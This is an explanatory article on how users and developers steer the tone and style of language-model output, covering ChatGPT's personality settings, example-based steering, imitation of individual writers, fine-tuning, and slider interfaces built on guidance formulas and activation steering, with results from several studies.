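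A better prompt asks for advice or an opinion and doesn't mention tone. Before the test, the user should clear their custom instructions and turn off memory. They should also turn off Fast answers, a feature that answers common factual questions without using memory or past chats. They should start a new chat for each reply, because earlier messages stay in the prompt and can affect the tone of later replies.

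The user can then collect five replies with warmth on More and five with it on Less, ask someone else to pair them up and hide the labels, and guess which reply in each pair came from More. If the setting has no effect, the chance of guessing all five pairs correctly is 1 in 32, or about 3%. Getting only two or three right doesn't show that the setting does nothing, but the effect is probably too small to matter to that user.

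If the setting works in this test but not in everyday use, a memory or custom instruction is the likely cause. Since May 2026, users have been able to tap a Sources icon below a reply to see which memories, past chats and custom instructions helped shape it. OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete.

### Three positions or free text

With a menu, users don't have to find the right words. It also helps developers, who can test three settings in advance but not every sentence a user might type. If a new model responds differently, they can adjust what each setting does without asking users to change anything.

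The main drawback is that users can choose from only three levels. Suppose that ordinary replies score 3 on a seven-point warmth scale and that More raises them to 6. A user who wants a 4 can't select it, because Default falls one point short and More overshoots by two. They could type "slightly warmer" instead, though the result would depend on how the model interprets "slightly".

Free text can also cover what the menu doesn't, such as the user's job or how much detail they need, as OpenAI's *Customizing ChatGPT* (2025) suggests. It can set conditions, such as warmth for personal problems but not for spreadsheets. TechRadar's reviewer used ChatGPT for both data analysis and idle conversation, and wanted sliders and a different personality for each chat. A written instruction can also rule something out completely, while the "Less emoji" setting still allows a few in chatty replies.

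Developers who build on OpenAI's models have had a separate control for length, called verbosity, since August 2025. It also has three positions: low, medium and high. Explicit instructions take priority over it, so a request for a five-paragraph essay should produce five paragraphs at any position, though the paragraphs may vary in length.

In November 2024, Anthropic added ready-made styles to Claude, including Concise and Formal, and let users create their own by uploading writing samples. Uploading samples helps people who can recognise the tone they want but struggle to describe it.

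## Steering with examples

Users of any chatbot can try something similar by pasting a few samples into the prompt and asking for more text like them. Unlike with labels learned in training, they can ask for a style that no developer planned for. How well this works depends on what the samples are used for, and *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two uses.

Examples can draw out an ability the model already has. For instance, a base model has learned enough from reviews to tell whether a film review is positive or negative, and a few labelled reviews in the prompt show it which question to answer and in what format. The right answer in this task doesn't depend on who is asking. Instruction-tuned models can often do such tasks from a plain request, without examples. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) found that base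 models given examples and rough hints about content produced answers as similar to those of finished assistants as the assistants' answers were to each other.

Examples can also override the model's defaults with new information about what a user wants. Suppose a user wants an email in their own style. They always open with the request, never write "I hope this finds you well", and sign off with one initial. The model doesn't have this information in advance, and by default it writes differently. It has to learn the style from samples (or a detailed description) and change its output to match. Sorensen and colleagues call this in-context steerability.

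### What instruction tuning does to each use

To test the second use, Sorensen and colleagues built Spectrum Suite, which combines more than 40 data sources into more than 90 tasks, most with no single right answer. In some tasks, the model predicts one person's survey answers or chatbot preferences. In others, it generates texts of a given kind, such as poems in a particular form, or outcomes of a random process, such as flips of a biased coin.

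Each test puts a task description and some examples in the prompt and measures how well the model predicts the next output. The researchers repeated this with more and more examples and averaged the results. They kept each prompt within 1,024 tokens, which left room for 2 to 55 examples in the tasks they reserved for final testing. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three model families, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. For the instruction-tuned versions, they used whichever of three prompt formats gave the best results. They ran the same experiment on eight ordinary tests of ability.

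| Test | Comparisons | Worse after instruction tuning | No significant difference | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Spectrum Suite | 76 | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| Loss on Spectrum Suite's free text | 144 | 117 | 25 | 2 |
| Accuracy on ordinary ability tests | 24 | 2 | 13 | 8 |

The counts in each accuracy row add up to one less than the stated total, which doesn't affect the pattern. Two of the seven improvements were in predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what developers train assistants for. Sorensen and colleagues presented the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

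Instruction tuning therefore seems to preserve the first use of examples and weaken the second. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that it gives models very strong priors, which a few examples can't overcome. To see how this could happen, suppose each sample email is five times as likely to come from a terse writer as from a formal one, so that two samples multiply the odds of "terse" by 25. A model that started at even odds would give "terse" a probability of 96%. A model that started at 99 to 1 against "terse" would give it only 20%, and would need a third sample to pass 50%.

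Real models don't do this sum explicitly, and the researchers didn't test this explanation against the others they proposed, such as too much training on questions with one right answer. They also tested only models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, so the evidence about the largest assistants is indirect.

### What a worse loss means

The loss in these tests depends on the probability that the model gave to what the person actually wrote or chose:

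loss = −log P(actual output | description, earlier examples)

Suppose a survey respondent disagrees with a statement, and two models both rank "agree" as the most likely answer. One gives "disagree" a probability of 40% and the other gives it 2%. Both are wrong, so their accuracy is the same, but their losses are 0.92 and 3.91. A model can therefore have a higher loss because it is overconfident, even if it is wrong no more often.

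This happened with Gemma on answers to the World Values Survey. The base version predicted 42.1% of the answers correctly and the instruction-tuned version 40.4%, but their average losses were 1.50 and 4.10. Those losses correspond to typical probabilities of 22% and less than 2% for the answer the person gave.

With free text, the losses of all the tokens add up. The test measures only how much probability the model gave to the person's own words, and the model doesn't write anything itself. An assistant that could write a good email in the right style can still have a high loss, because it put most of its probability on one version and the person wrote another. Lake and colleagues also found that the drop in variety after this kind of training comes largely from removing irrelevant and unhelpful content and from combining information from several answers into one longer answer, so users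 may not miss some of that variety.

That argument doesn't explain the 35 falls in accuracy, where the model's first choice was wrong more often. But if a product has to write one good email, only readers can tell whether a model with a worse loss writes worse emails. Loss matters more directly when software has to estimate how likely a user is to want something, for example when an agent must either act or ask first.

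### Training a model to follow examples

Spectrum Tuning, the method that gives the paper its name, fine-tunes a base model on part of Spectrum Suite. It works like this:

1. Pick a task, and take its description and a set of examples, such as one person's answers to a survey.
2. Shuffle the examples.
3. Leave out the description one time in five.
4. Join everything into one text, with an end marker after each output.
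5. Compute the loss on the outputs only, not on the description or the survey questions, and adjust the weights to lower it. If the description is missing, skip the first output too, because the model has nothing to predict it from.

With *z* for the description, *x* for the inputs and *y* for the outputs, training lowers this quantity:

loss = −sum over k of log P(yₖ | z, x₁, y₁, …, xₖ₋₁, yₖ₋₁, xₖ)

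This resembles the third step of SteerLM, with earlier examples in place of scores. For the first output, the model has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits. For later outputs, it does best by adjusting to the examples so far. For example, one training task asks for a random country in Asia and supplies a shuffled list of Asian countries. A model that always gave the same country would have a high loss on the rest of the list.

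Sorensen and colleagues then tested the models on data sources kept out of training. The table shows Gemma's accuracy on three of these tasks, with the loss in brackets. In the number game, people judge whether a number fits a hidden rule.

| Task | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey answers | 42.1% (1.50) | 40.4% (4.10) | 42.6% (1.36) |
| Number game | 64.3% (0.705) | 65.6% (1.80) | 70.2% (0.639) |
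| Chatbot preferences | 38.0% (1.62) | 44.6% (4.94) | 38.6% (1.43) |

Across the three model families, Spectrum Tuning had a lower loss than the base model in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other. Its accuracy was higher in only three of the 15, tied in ten and lower in two. On free text, it tied with the base model in 28 comparisons, did better in four and did worse in one. So for someone who wants text in a particular style, the method mostly keeps what the base model could already do.

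The clearest advantage of Spectrum-tuned models over base models is that they need fewer examples. On 22 tasks with many valid answers, the researchers generated 100 answers from each model and counted the different valid ones. Given only a description, Spectrum-tuned models averaged 36.7, base models 5.8 and instruction-tuned models 11.7. With three examples, the averages rose to 49.2, 44.2 and 20.7, so the base models nearly caught up.

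Spectrum-tuned models are not meant to replace a chat assistant. They often ignored requests such as "in five words" and generally did worse than instruction-tuned models on tests of ability. They also follow any description or set of examples, including harmful ones, unless a developer adds safeguards.

### Imitating one person's writing

Spectrum Suite is a limited test of whether a model can copy someone's prose style, because a prompt of 1,024 tokens holds only a few emails. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested this with texts by 400 ordinary writers. One model summarised a real text, and other models were then given the summary and five random samples by the same writer and asked for a new text. A classifier trained on the writers' real texts picked the five most likely authors of each new text. The table shows how often the imitated writer was among those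 five when Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the text.

| Kind of text | No samples | Five samples | The person's real texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 87.7% | 92.2% | 94.9% |
| Emails | 28.9% | 59.6% | 79.8% |
| Forum posts | 19.1% | 35.6% | 89.7% |
| Blog posts | 19.6% | 44.3% | 95.5% |

Samples helped with every kind of text, and helped most with emails. The high scores for news are weak evidence of matching style, because journalists tend to cover distinct topics and the summary reveals the topic. On blogs and forums, the imitations still differed greatly from the writers' own texts. GPTZero, an AI detector, classified between 19% and 54% of Gemini's texts as human when the model had samples, and fewer than 2% when it had none.

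*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) reports a worse result for 50 bloggers. Its main measure was LUAR, a model trained to recognise whether two texts have the same author. Posts by the same blogger had an average similarity of 0.756, and posts by different bloggers 0.626. Imitations by Qwen 3 32B scored 0.484 without samples of the blogger's writing and 0.508 with five, so by this measure they were less like the target blogger's posts than other bloggers' posts were on average.

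The gap may be exaggerated, because LUAR's training included no AI text, and the model was asked for two or three paragraphs while the bloggers wrote freely. The samples did have some effect. When Sawant compared the generated posts only with each other, LUAR scored two posts with the same target higher than two with different targets about 92% of the time. Different samples seem to change the model's writing in different ways, but all of it still shares a common style.

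Neither study asked people to judge the texts, and both used models that are now old or fairly small. Newer models may do better, but *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (Patel, Kini and colleagues, 2026) still reports modest results with small models from more recent families. An LLM judge gave its best-performing method average style scores between 2.1 and 3.5 out of 5.

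Rough notes can't replace samples of finished writing when a model has to match a user's style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), a model drafted texts from bullet points that participants had written. Drafts for the same participant were no more similar in style than drafts for different participants.

### Samples or a written description

Patel and colleagues compared writing samples with a written description of a person's style, using research abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts. They chose the four most relevant past texts by each person and had a model turn them into a profile covering 28 aspects of style, such as hedging and sentence length, with quotations as evidence. They scored the generated texts by their word overlap with what the person had written. Texts written from the profile alone scored worse than texts written from the samples in all 27 comparisons.

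The profile was more useful for revising a draft while the samples stayed in the prompt. This full method beat a simple prompt with the same samples in 25 of 27 comparisons, by 10.2% on average. But a single prompt with more detailed instructions achieved most of the improvement. Its instructions were to identify the writer's habits silently, draft the text, check it against the samples and return only the final version. This takes one request instead of four, so it is the obvious version to try first.

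Sawant found almost no difference between posts written from samples and posts written from a profile, with LUAR scores of 0.508 and 0.502. An LLM judge scored the profile much higher, finding 54% of the blogger's typical traits in posts written from it and 43% in posts written from samples. But the bloggers' own posts also scored only 43%, so the judge can't have been measuring how much a text resembled the real author's writing. The judge had listed the traits in much the same way as the model that wrote the profile, which gave the profile an advantage. Its list of traits also changed considerably from run to run when Sawant repeated that step.

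Descriptions may work better for opinions than for prose style. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, condensed examples of people's judgments into written summaries of their values. The summaries kept more than 70% of the information useful for predicting further judgments.

Users can also read and correct a description, and it can be better for layout. On product reviews, Patel and colleagues' profile alone scored 1.0 to 1.5 points higher for formatting than samples did, perhaps because models copied how the prompt laid out the samples. It makes sense to use samples for wording and a plain instruction for anything easy to state, such as "one paragraph, no headings".

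### Prompting or fine-tuning

The best evidence that fine-tuning imitates style better than prompting comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). AI models and graduates of leading writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. In one condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from instructions and examples. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 authors from the same group. Readers chose between a human passage and an AI passage without knowing which was which.

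The paper reports odds ratios, meaning the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one. A ratio of 1 means no preference. Because readers had to choose one of the two passages, a ratio of 8.16 means they chose the AI passage 74% of the time. The table gives the ratios, with the matching percentages in brackets.

| Readers and question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
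|---|---|---|
| 28 trained writers, closer style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| 28 trained writers, better writing | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| 516 general readers, closer style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| 516 general readers, better writing | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

Fine-tuning reversed the trained writers' preference. It also reduced the share of AI passages flagged by Pangram, an AI detector, from 97% with prompting to 3%. General readers saw no difference in style between the prompted and human passages, and hardly agreed with one another when comparing them. A product team that tests imitation only on untrained readers could therefore miss faults that a practised reader would notice.

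Fine-tuning and running a model cost a median of $81 per author, and results were no better for authors with more text to train on. But all the authors had published books, so this doesn't show that fine-tuning would work for someone with twenty emails. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which also fine-tuned GPT-4o on individual authors, reports that fine-tuning took an average of 583 times as many tokens as prompting. The prompted models in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study are long out of date, and current ones may have narrowed the gap.

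Fine-tuning has helped with short texts too. Zhang, Ni and colleagues tested it on headlines, paper titles and tweets in *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026). On paper titles, the small model Qwen3-8B had a word-overlap score of 0.461 with fine-tuning and 0.372 with five samples in the prompt. Their own method, which adjusts the model's token scores instead of its weights, reached 0.440. It avoids storing a separate model for each person, but chatbot users can't apply it themselves because it requires access to the token scores.

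For most individual users, putting samples in the prompt is the practical choice. Fine-tuning makes sense for a company that has a large body of text in one voice, the right to use it, and enough work to justify the effort.

### Choosing the examples

About five samples is a reasonable start. Wang and colleagues tried two to ten samples and found little difference. If five good samples don't work, a better instruction will probably help more than five more.

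Evidence conflicts on whether the samples should vary in topic. When Wang and colleagues chose samples on the same topic as the new text, the share of imitated emails that the classifier linked to the right person fell from 69% to 36%. They suggest that samples on one topic show too little of a person's range. In tests by Patel and colleagues, however, relevant samples beat random ones in all 27 comparisons of word overlap. But word overlap is a weak test of imitation, because a past text on the same subject is likely to supply some of the right words whatever its style.

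To steer style, it seems safer to use examples of one kind of writing, such as work emails, on a mix of topics. Similar examples make more sense for a monthly report that should cover the same topics as the last one.

Samples can also mislead when they are too alike. One researcher in Patel and colleagues' data had four impersonal abstracts, so the resulting profile included a warning against personal pronouns, but the researcher's next abstract used "we propose". Matching the samples to the length of the new text had mixed effects in Wang and colleagues' tests, so it doesn't seem worth much trouble.

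None of these studies directly measured the effect of example order. Sorensen and colleagues shuffled examples during training to teach their models that order carries no information, but ordinary chatbots may not have had this training. A developer can test for an effect by putting the same examples in three different orders and generating several replies with each. If replies differ more between orders than within one order, the order matters, and the developer should either keep it constant or vary it deliberately.

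The most serious risk is that the model copies the samples' content instead of their style. Patel and colleagues warn that generated text can repeat sentences from a person's earlier documents and invent figures. One reviewer in their data signed off with a web address and the year 2008, which would be wrong in a review written today. In one of Sawant's tests, the model was imitating a blogger who quoted religious poems with full attribution, but it invented a small anonymous poem, supposedly found in an old prayer book, and wrote about that instead.

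Several checks can catch this:

- Trace every name, date and figure in the output to the request. Anything that appears only in the samples is probably copied, and anything that appears in neither is probably invented.
- Search for runs of eight or more words that the output shares with a sample.
- Ask for a text on a subject far from the samples. If their subjects keep turning up, the model is copying content.
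- Replace the samples with another person's and repeat the request. If the result hardly changes, the samples aren't doing much.

Developers also need to keep the person's own words out of the test request. When Sawant's requests included the first sentence of the real post, an LLM judge rated half of the posts written *without* samples as possibly by the same author. When the requests used neutral summaries instead, the figure fell to 22%.

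## Sliders in place of repeated prompting

Someone who wants a slightly warmer answer usually has to type another request, and often several. Asking for "warmer" can overshoot, asking for "a bit less warm" can then fall short, and the user has to read a new draft each time. In one study, a participant who wanted a text cut to half its length got one cut to a fifth, and could only keep adding adverbs to the request to correct it. A slider lets the user set the amount by position instead of describing it in words, and it can offer levels that a three-way menu leaves out.

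Three research systems, built on small open models, offer users sliders in place of repeated prompting. One derives the sliders from the user's prompt, another finds them in the model's drafts, and the third uses sliders its developers chose in advance.

### Turning a phrase into a slider

*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called Malleable Prompting. The user types a request such as "Write a funny blog post in three paragraphs comparing two phones", and the software turns parts of it into controls. "Funny" becomes a slider because it can vary by degree, and "three paragraphs" becomes a counter. An instruction to add a table becomes an on-off switch, and a choice of topic, such as camera or battery, becomes a drop-down menu. The counter and the menu edit the prompt, but the slider changes the token probabilities.

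At each step, the software runs the model once with the phrase and once without it. The difference between the two log-probabilities of a token is the phrase's effect on that token, and the slider multiplies this effect:

log p(token) = log p(token without phrase) + strength × [log p(token with phrase) − log p(token without phrase)]

The software then rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to one. At a strength of 0, the model writes as if the phrase weren't there. At 1, the two "without" terms cancel, which leaves the ordinary prompt. Strengths above 1 exaggerate the phrase's effect. The slider runs from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.5.

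Suppose the task is to give interview advice, the phrase is "warm", and the reply so far reads "Interviewers are". To keep the sums short, only three words can come next:

| Next word | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| busy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| people | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| friendly | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

The first two columns are the model's probabilities without and with the phrase. For "friendly", the logarithms are −2.30 and −1.20, so the phrase adds 1.10. At a strength of 2 it adds 2.20, which raises −2.30 to −0.10, or a probability of about 0.90 before rescaling. The same steps give 0.15 for "busy" and 0.53 for "people". Dividing each of the three by their total, 1.58, gives the third column.

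The phrase makes "people" more likely at a strength of 1, but higher strengths make it less likely again because "friendly" gains faster. A strong setting therefore favours the few words most typical of the phrase, which may be why text generated at a slider's highest settings can read like a caricature.

Rare words are a bigger danger. Suppose a fourth word has a probability of 0.00001 without the phrase and 0.001 with it. Users would almost never see it at a strength of 1, but at 3 its probability would rise to about 74%. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) uses the same formula with a cut-off, so that the software avoids any word with a very low probability under the full prompt. Zhang and colleagues' rule has no cut-off, and anyone building on it should probably add one.

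The formula predates this slider. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) borrowed the idea from image generation to make language models follow prompts more closely. *Context Steering* (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) used it to scale the effect of facts about the user, such as "I am a toddler". In *Context Steering*, 0 means the ordinary prompt, which is 1 on Zhang and colleagues' scale, and 2 matches the top of the Malleable Prompting slider. A strength value copied from one paper into another system can therefore be badly wrong.

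Scaling a preference can change content as well as tone. In one of He and colleagues' examples, a user who likes comedies asks about *Blade Runner 2049*, a serious science-fiction film. With the ordinary prompt, the model's answer includes a warning that the user may not find the film very funny. At the highest strength, the answer describes one actor's delivery as "over-the-top and campy" and as a source of comic relief. He and colleagues present the second answer as successful personalisation, but it could mislead someone deciding whether to watch the film.

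When several sliders are in use, the software adds their effects. It measures each effect against the bare task, so phrases with similar meanings count twice. If "warm" and "friendly" had exactly the same effect, setting both to 1 would be the same as setting either to 2. Extra sliders also need more computation. Three sliders take five runs of the model per token, although a graphics processor can do these in parallel.

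### How far the phrase slider moves the text

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with numeric instructions in the prompt, such as "formality: 2/7". Using 100 real writing prompts and 35 attributes, they generated texts at seven levels of intensity. An LLM judge then rated how strongly each text showed the attribute, from 1 to 7. A line through the ratings would have a slope of 1 if each step up raised the rating by one point. The mean slope was 0.61 for their method and 0.32 for numeric instructions, so ratings rose by about 3.7 and 1.9 points respectively from the lowest level to the highest.

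The judge agreed only moderately with three of the researchers on 126 texts they also rated, with a kappa of 0.41, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A second judge gave slopes of 0.58 and 0.31, so the advantage doesn't depend on using one particular model as the judge, though the two models may share the same biases.

A more serious problem is that the test used seven strengths from −10 to 10, spaced 3.33 apart, while the slider people used runs from 0 to 3. The whole slider fits between two neighbouring test levels, so the slope can't show whether the slider's positions are evenly spaced, which is what a user would notice. Zhang and colleagues set the maximum at 3 because the effect stopped growing at about 3.33.

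The average also hides large differences between attributes:

| Attribute | Slope with numeric instruction | Slope with scaled phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Forgiving | 0.23 | 0.84 |
| Anger | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Warmth | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Friendly | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Generous | 0.31 | −0.08 |

Warmth and friendliness were among the five attributes for which the numeric instruction worked better, perhaps because assistants are friendly by default. If "be friendly" hardly changes the token probabilities, the slider has little difference to multiply. For someone who wants warmer interview advice, this evidence favours typing a number over using the slider.

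Controlling several attributes at once also weakened the effect. The slope fell from 0.74 with one attribute to 0.43 with three, though the slope for numeric instructions also fell, from 0.45 to 0.26.

The paper's sample outputs show some side effects. An announcement of a campus event grew from 37 words to 51 as the strength of "enthusiastic" rose from 0 to 3. An explanation of language models written without "playful" included a warning that the model's answers may be incorrect or biased, but the versions at strengths of 1, 2 and 3 did not. A strength of 1 is the ordinary prompt, so a user who just typed "playful" would have lost the warning too.

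Malleable Prompting helps users see what a slider has done. Clicking a slider highlights in green the words it made more likely and in red the words it made less likely. When Zhang and colleagues changed a slider's strength, the green words became more or less likely as predicted 85% of the time, but the red words only 58%. The highlights also can't show text that the slider removed, such as a warning.

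### Matching a target with phrase sliders

Twelve daily users of language models tried the system and an ordinary chat interface with the same small model, Qwen3-8B. They had to reproduce target texts, a method Vafa and colleagues have used on a much larger scale. One set of targets was an email about a changed deadline, written for a colleague, then a manager, then a client. The other was an explanation of language models for three audiences.

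Each target had four preferences, such as a formal tone or bullet points. Participants' texts met an average of 3.61 of the four with Malleable Prompting and 3.31 with chat (p = 0.036), or about 90% against 83%. This modest gain is little evidence of fine adjustment, because the raters scored each preference only as met or not met, so a slightly formal email and a very formal one could both get the point. The system also suggested preferences, highlighted words and kept a map of earlier versions, so the sliders may not account for the whole gain.

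Participants rated their sense of control at 6.25 out of 7 with these controls, against 4.08 with chat. Sliders made up 52% of the controls they created but 86% of the adjustments they made, and they used sliders mostly for tone. They tended to use switches to include or leave out content and menus to set the audience, and they rarely changed either after setting them.

### Finding sliders in the model's drafts

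Malleable Prompting can suggest phrases, but each slider still needs one. This is less help to a writer who feels that a draft is wrong and can't say why. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, start from the ways in which the model's own drafts differ:

1. The model, Qwen3.5-4B, writes 30 drafts for the same prompt, with enough randomness to make them vary.
2. For each draft, the software records the activations at layer 21 and averages them over the tokens. This gives one long list of numbers per draft.
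3. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the three directions in which these lists vary most.
4. Another model, Llama 3 8B, reads three drafts from each end of a direction and names the difference, for example "formality".
5. The software removes sliders with near-duplicate names and shows the rest beside the draft, with sample text from both ends.

PCA is easiest to picture when each list has only two numbers, so each draft is a point on a graph. PCA first subtracts the average draft from every draft, which centres the points on zero. Suppose four drafts then lie at (4, 3), (−4, −3), (−0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). They spread out most along the line through the first two, in the direction (0.8, 0.6). A draft's position on this line is 0.8 times its first number plus 0.6 times its second, so the four positions are 5, −5, 0 and 0.

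The second direction is at right angles to the first, and the drafts' positions along it are 0, 0, 1 and −1. The squared positions add up to 50 for the first direction and 2 for the second, so the first accounts for 96% of the variation. If the draft at 5 is formal and the one at −5 is chatty, the naming model will probably call the first direction "formality".

The slider then uses activation steering to push the model along the direction as it writes:

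h′ = h + |h| × (α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + α₃v₃)

Here *h* is the list of activations for the current token, and |h| is its length, the square root of the sum of the squared activations. Each *v* is a direction with a length of one, and each α is the strength set by a slider, from −1.5 to 1.5. Multiplying by |h| keeps the change in proportion to that length.

For example, if *h* is (6, 8), its length is 10. Setting the formality slider to 0.5 adds 10 × 0.5 × (0.8, 0.6), or (4, 3), and the activations become (10, 11). The later layers compute the token scores from the changed activations, so words typical of the formal drafts should become more likely. This works only to the extent that the model represents formality along a roughly straight line, and models don't represent every quality that way.

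A slider at its limit adds a vector one and a half times as long as the activations. Because the PCA directions are at right angles, three sliders at their limits together add a vector about 2.6 times as long as the activations. A developer should therefore test combinations of sliders as well as each one alone.

If no slider fits, the user can type the name of a quality. The software then makes a direction for it by contrastive activation addition, using prompts for and against that quality.

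### Do the discovered sliders match what people want?

PCA finds what varies most, which may not be what a writer cares about. In an earlier paper, *Sampling Reveals Style*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) asked eight people which sliders they would like for 20 prompts and collected 245 requests. They compared these requests with the names of the top two directions for each prompt. With Qwen3.5-4B, 73% of the names matched a request. The two directions covered 44% of what each person had asked for, and the most that two could have covered was about 52%.

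Names counted as a match if a text-similarity program rated them close enough. In a separate test, people rated the texts themselves, and in 76% of ratings, samples from the two ends fitted the name mostly or very well.

Results depended heavily on the model. With DeepSeek-7B-Chat, an older model, only 35% of the names matched a request, because its drafts varied mainly in format and structure. In preliminary experiments, the PCA directions steered less strongly than directions made from contrasting examples.

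Some of the slider names are hard to understand without the sample texts. For a team announcement, DimSteer offered Formality, Enthusiasm and Tone, and it isn't clear what more "tone" would mean. For a night market, it offered both Vivid and Sensational, which are hard to tell apart by name.

### Less effort, but no clear gain in control

Mallavarapu and Gu tested DimSteer with 16 people, 13 of whom used AI for writing every day. Each person revised the same five texts with sliders and with ordinary prompting. In the slider condition, they could use only sliders, including any they added by name, although the full system also accepts typed instructions.

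| Measure (median unless noted) | Prompting | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Workload, from 1 to 7 | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| Perceived success, from 1 to 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Average time per task | 5.7 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| Revisions per task | 3.5 | 4.5 |

All 16 participants reported a lower workload with sliders, based on the average of five ratings, including mental demand, effort and frustration. They also finished faster, even though the software took about 15 seconds to produce a new draft after they moved a slider.

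Perceived success did not differ reliably (p = 0.513), but with only 16 people, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Participants also judged their own success, and nobody else rated the texts, so the study can't show that the results were equally good.

The ban on typed instructions makes the drop in effort harder to interpret. People may have settled for a draft sooner because they had only a few sliders to try. But the ban probably also made the sliders seem more limiting than they would be in the full system. Nine people felt more in control with sliders and seven with prompting. For their own writing, eight would choose sliders and eight prompting, and several asked for both.

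Participants were also unsure whether each slider changed only what its name described. Their median rating for that statement was 4.5, not significantly above the neutral 4 (p = 0.074). Thirteen of the 16 used a view that marked the differences between drafts, which is a sensible feature to copy.

### Recognising a preference or naming it

Interface designers have long advised making options visible so that people don't have to remember them. DimSteer applies this advice to style. All 16 participants agreed that its sliders offered changes they wanted, and 15 said they would not have thought to ask for those changes in a prompt. One participant wanted a description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable but hadn't known how to describe this. They found a slider named Dissonance and liked it.

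The 15 out of 16 figure probably overstates how much was new to them. They gave this rating after using the sliders, when it is hard to recall what they would have thought of unaided. Before seeing the sliders, they had said what they wanted to change, and some had already described what a slider offered in other words. For example, someone who wanted a message "more straight to the point" then chose the slider for directness. Mallavarapu and Gu quote several of these statements but don't count how many matched a slider.

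In a follow-up, eight other people saw the names of DimSteer's sliders alongside names suggested by GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial chat model. They marked which names were useful and which they would have thought of themselves.

| Share of judgments | Found in drafts | Suggested by GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 81% | 84% |
| Would have thought of it | 52% | 68% |
| Useful, but would not have thought of it | 29% | 17% |

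These people thought they would have come up with about half of DimSteer's sliders themselves. They still preferred its set in 21 of 32 comparisons, so the drafts seem to reveal some less obvious options. But they saw only the names and never moved a slider.

For most products, asking a language model to suggest a few qualities looks like the better first step, because it requires no access to activations and the suggestions were about as useful. Zhang and colleagues included a button that adds suggested preferences to a prompt. Participants used it for 22 of their 24 opening prompts and kept the result unchanged in 17.

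### Sliders for standing preferences

*Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2025) used sliders that the developers had defined in advance, such as one from budget to luxury. The sliders change the content of the advice, including the kind of restaurant the chatbot recommends.

GPT-4o wrote 50 to 80 sample replies for each end of each slider. A simple classifier then learned how much weight to give each activation to tell the two groups apart, and these weights became the steering direction. The user sees a scale from −100 to 100, which the software converts to the model's usable range of steering strengths.

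Bo and colleagues estimated that range with a score that rewards the intended change and penalises text the model finds improbable:

score = (effect at this strength − effect at zero) / (perplexity at this strength / perplexity at zero)

For example, if a strength raises the effect by 0.10 but doubles the perplexity, the score is 0.05. The usable range was about −30 to 30 for Gemma 2 9B but only −10 to 10 for Qwen2.5-7B, so a developer who changes the model has to set the range again.

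Fourteen people planned gifts, holidays, restaurant visits and meals with four versions of the chatbot. They first rated their real preferences from 1 to 10. The researchers then measured how well the chatbot's suggestions matched those preferences by comparing the suggestions with Yelp reviews of, for example, cheap and expensive places.

| Version | How the strength is set | Correlation with stated preference |
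|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No steering | 0.11 |
| Slider | The user moves it at any time | 0.46 |
| Calibration | The user first chooses between pairs of replies | 0.59 |
| Learning | Software infers it from the user's complaints | 0.26 |

The slider did much better than prompting, but Bo and colleagues describe their prompting version as a relatively weak baseline because it gave users no help with wording. The correlations also seem to count each turn of a conversation separately, so they are based on fewer independent observations than it appears.

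Calibration has the highest correlation, but steering may not be the reason. The steering strength it set had almost no correlation with what the chatbot then suggested (0.04). For one person, it wrongly set a strong preference for budget gifts, and they had to keep typing requests for luxury. At least some of the good match came from typed requests that corrected the steering.

People set their own slider in the direction of their stated preference in 86% of cases. In the other cases, some may have misread the scale or changed their minds. One participant pointed out that a number doesn't show how the chatbot understands a preference. The four versions didn't differ significantly in satisfaction, perceived control or likelihood of future use.

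Sliders are most promising for a preference that stays the same while requests vary. Someone on a low income could leave the slider towards budget and type "I want to treat myself", and the chatbot should suggest an affordable treat. This works only if the typed request still has an effect. When Bo and colleagues tested the cost slider on five models, adding a typed preference made a significant difference in only one, Gemma 2 9B, so they used that model in the study. In the other four, the slider might override what the user types.

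### Choosing between a slider and words

The three user studies had 42 participants in total. Most of them used language models often, so the results may not apply to beginners, who might gain more from not having to write prompts or might find the scales confusing. The models had between 4 and 9 billion parameters and are far weaker than the assistants most people use. A stronger model may follow "slightly warmer" more accurately, which would reduce the advantage of a slider, but none of the studies tested this. Cai and colleagues found that plain prompting followed instructions better than activation steering.

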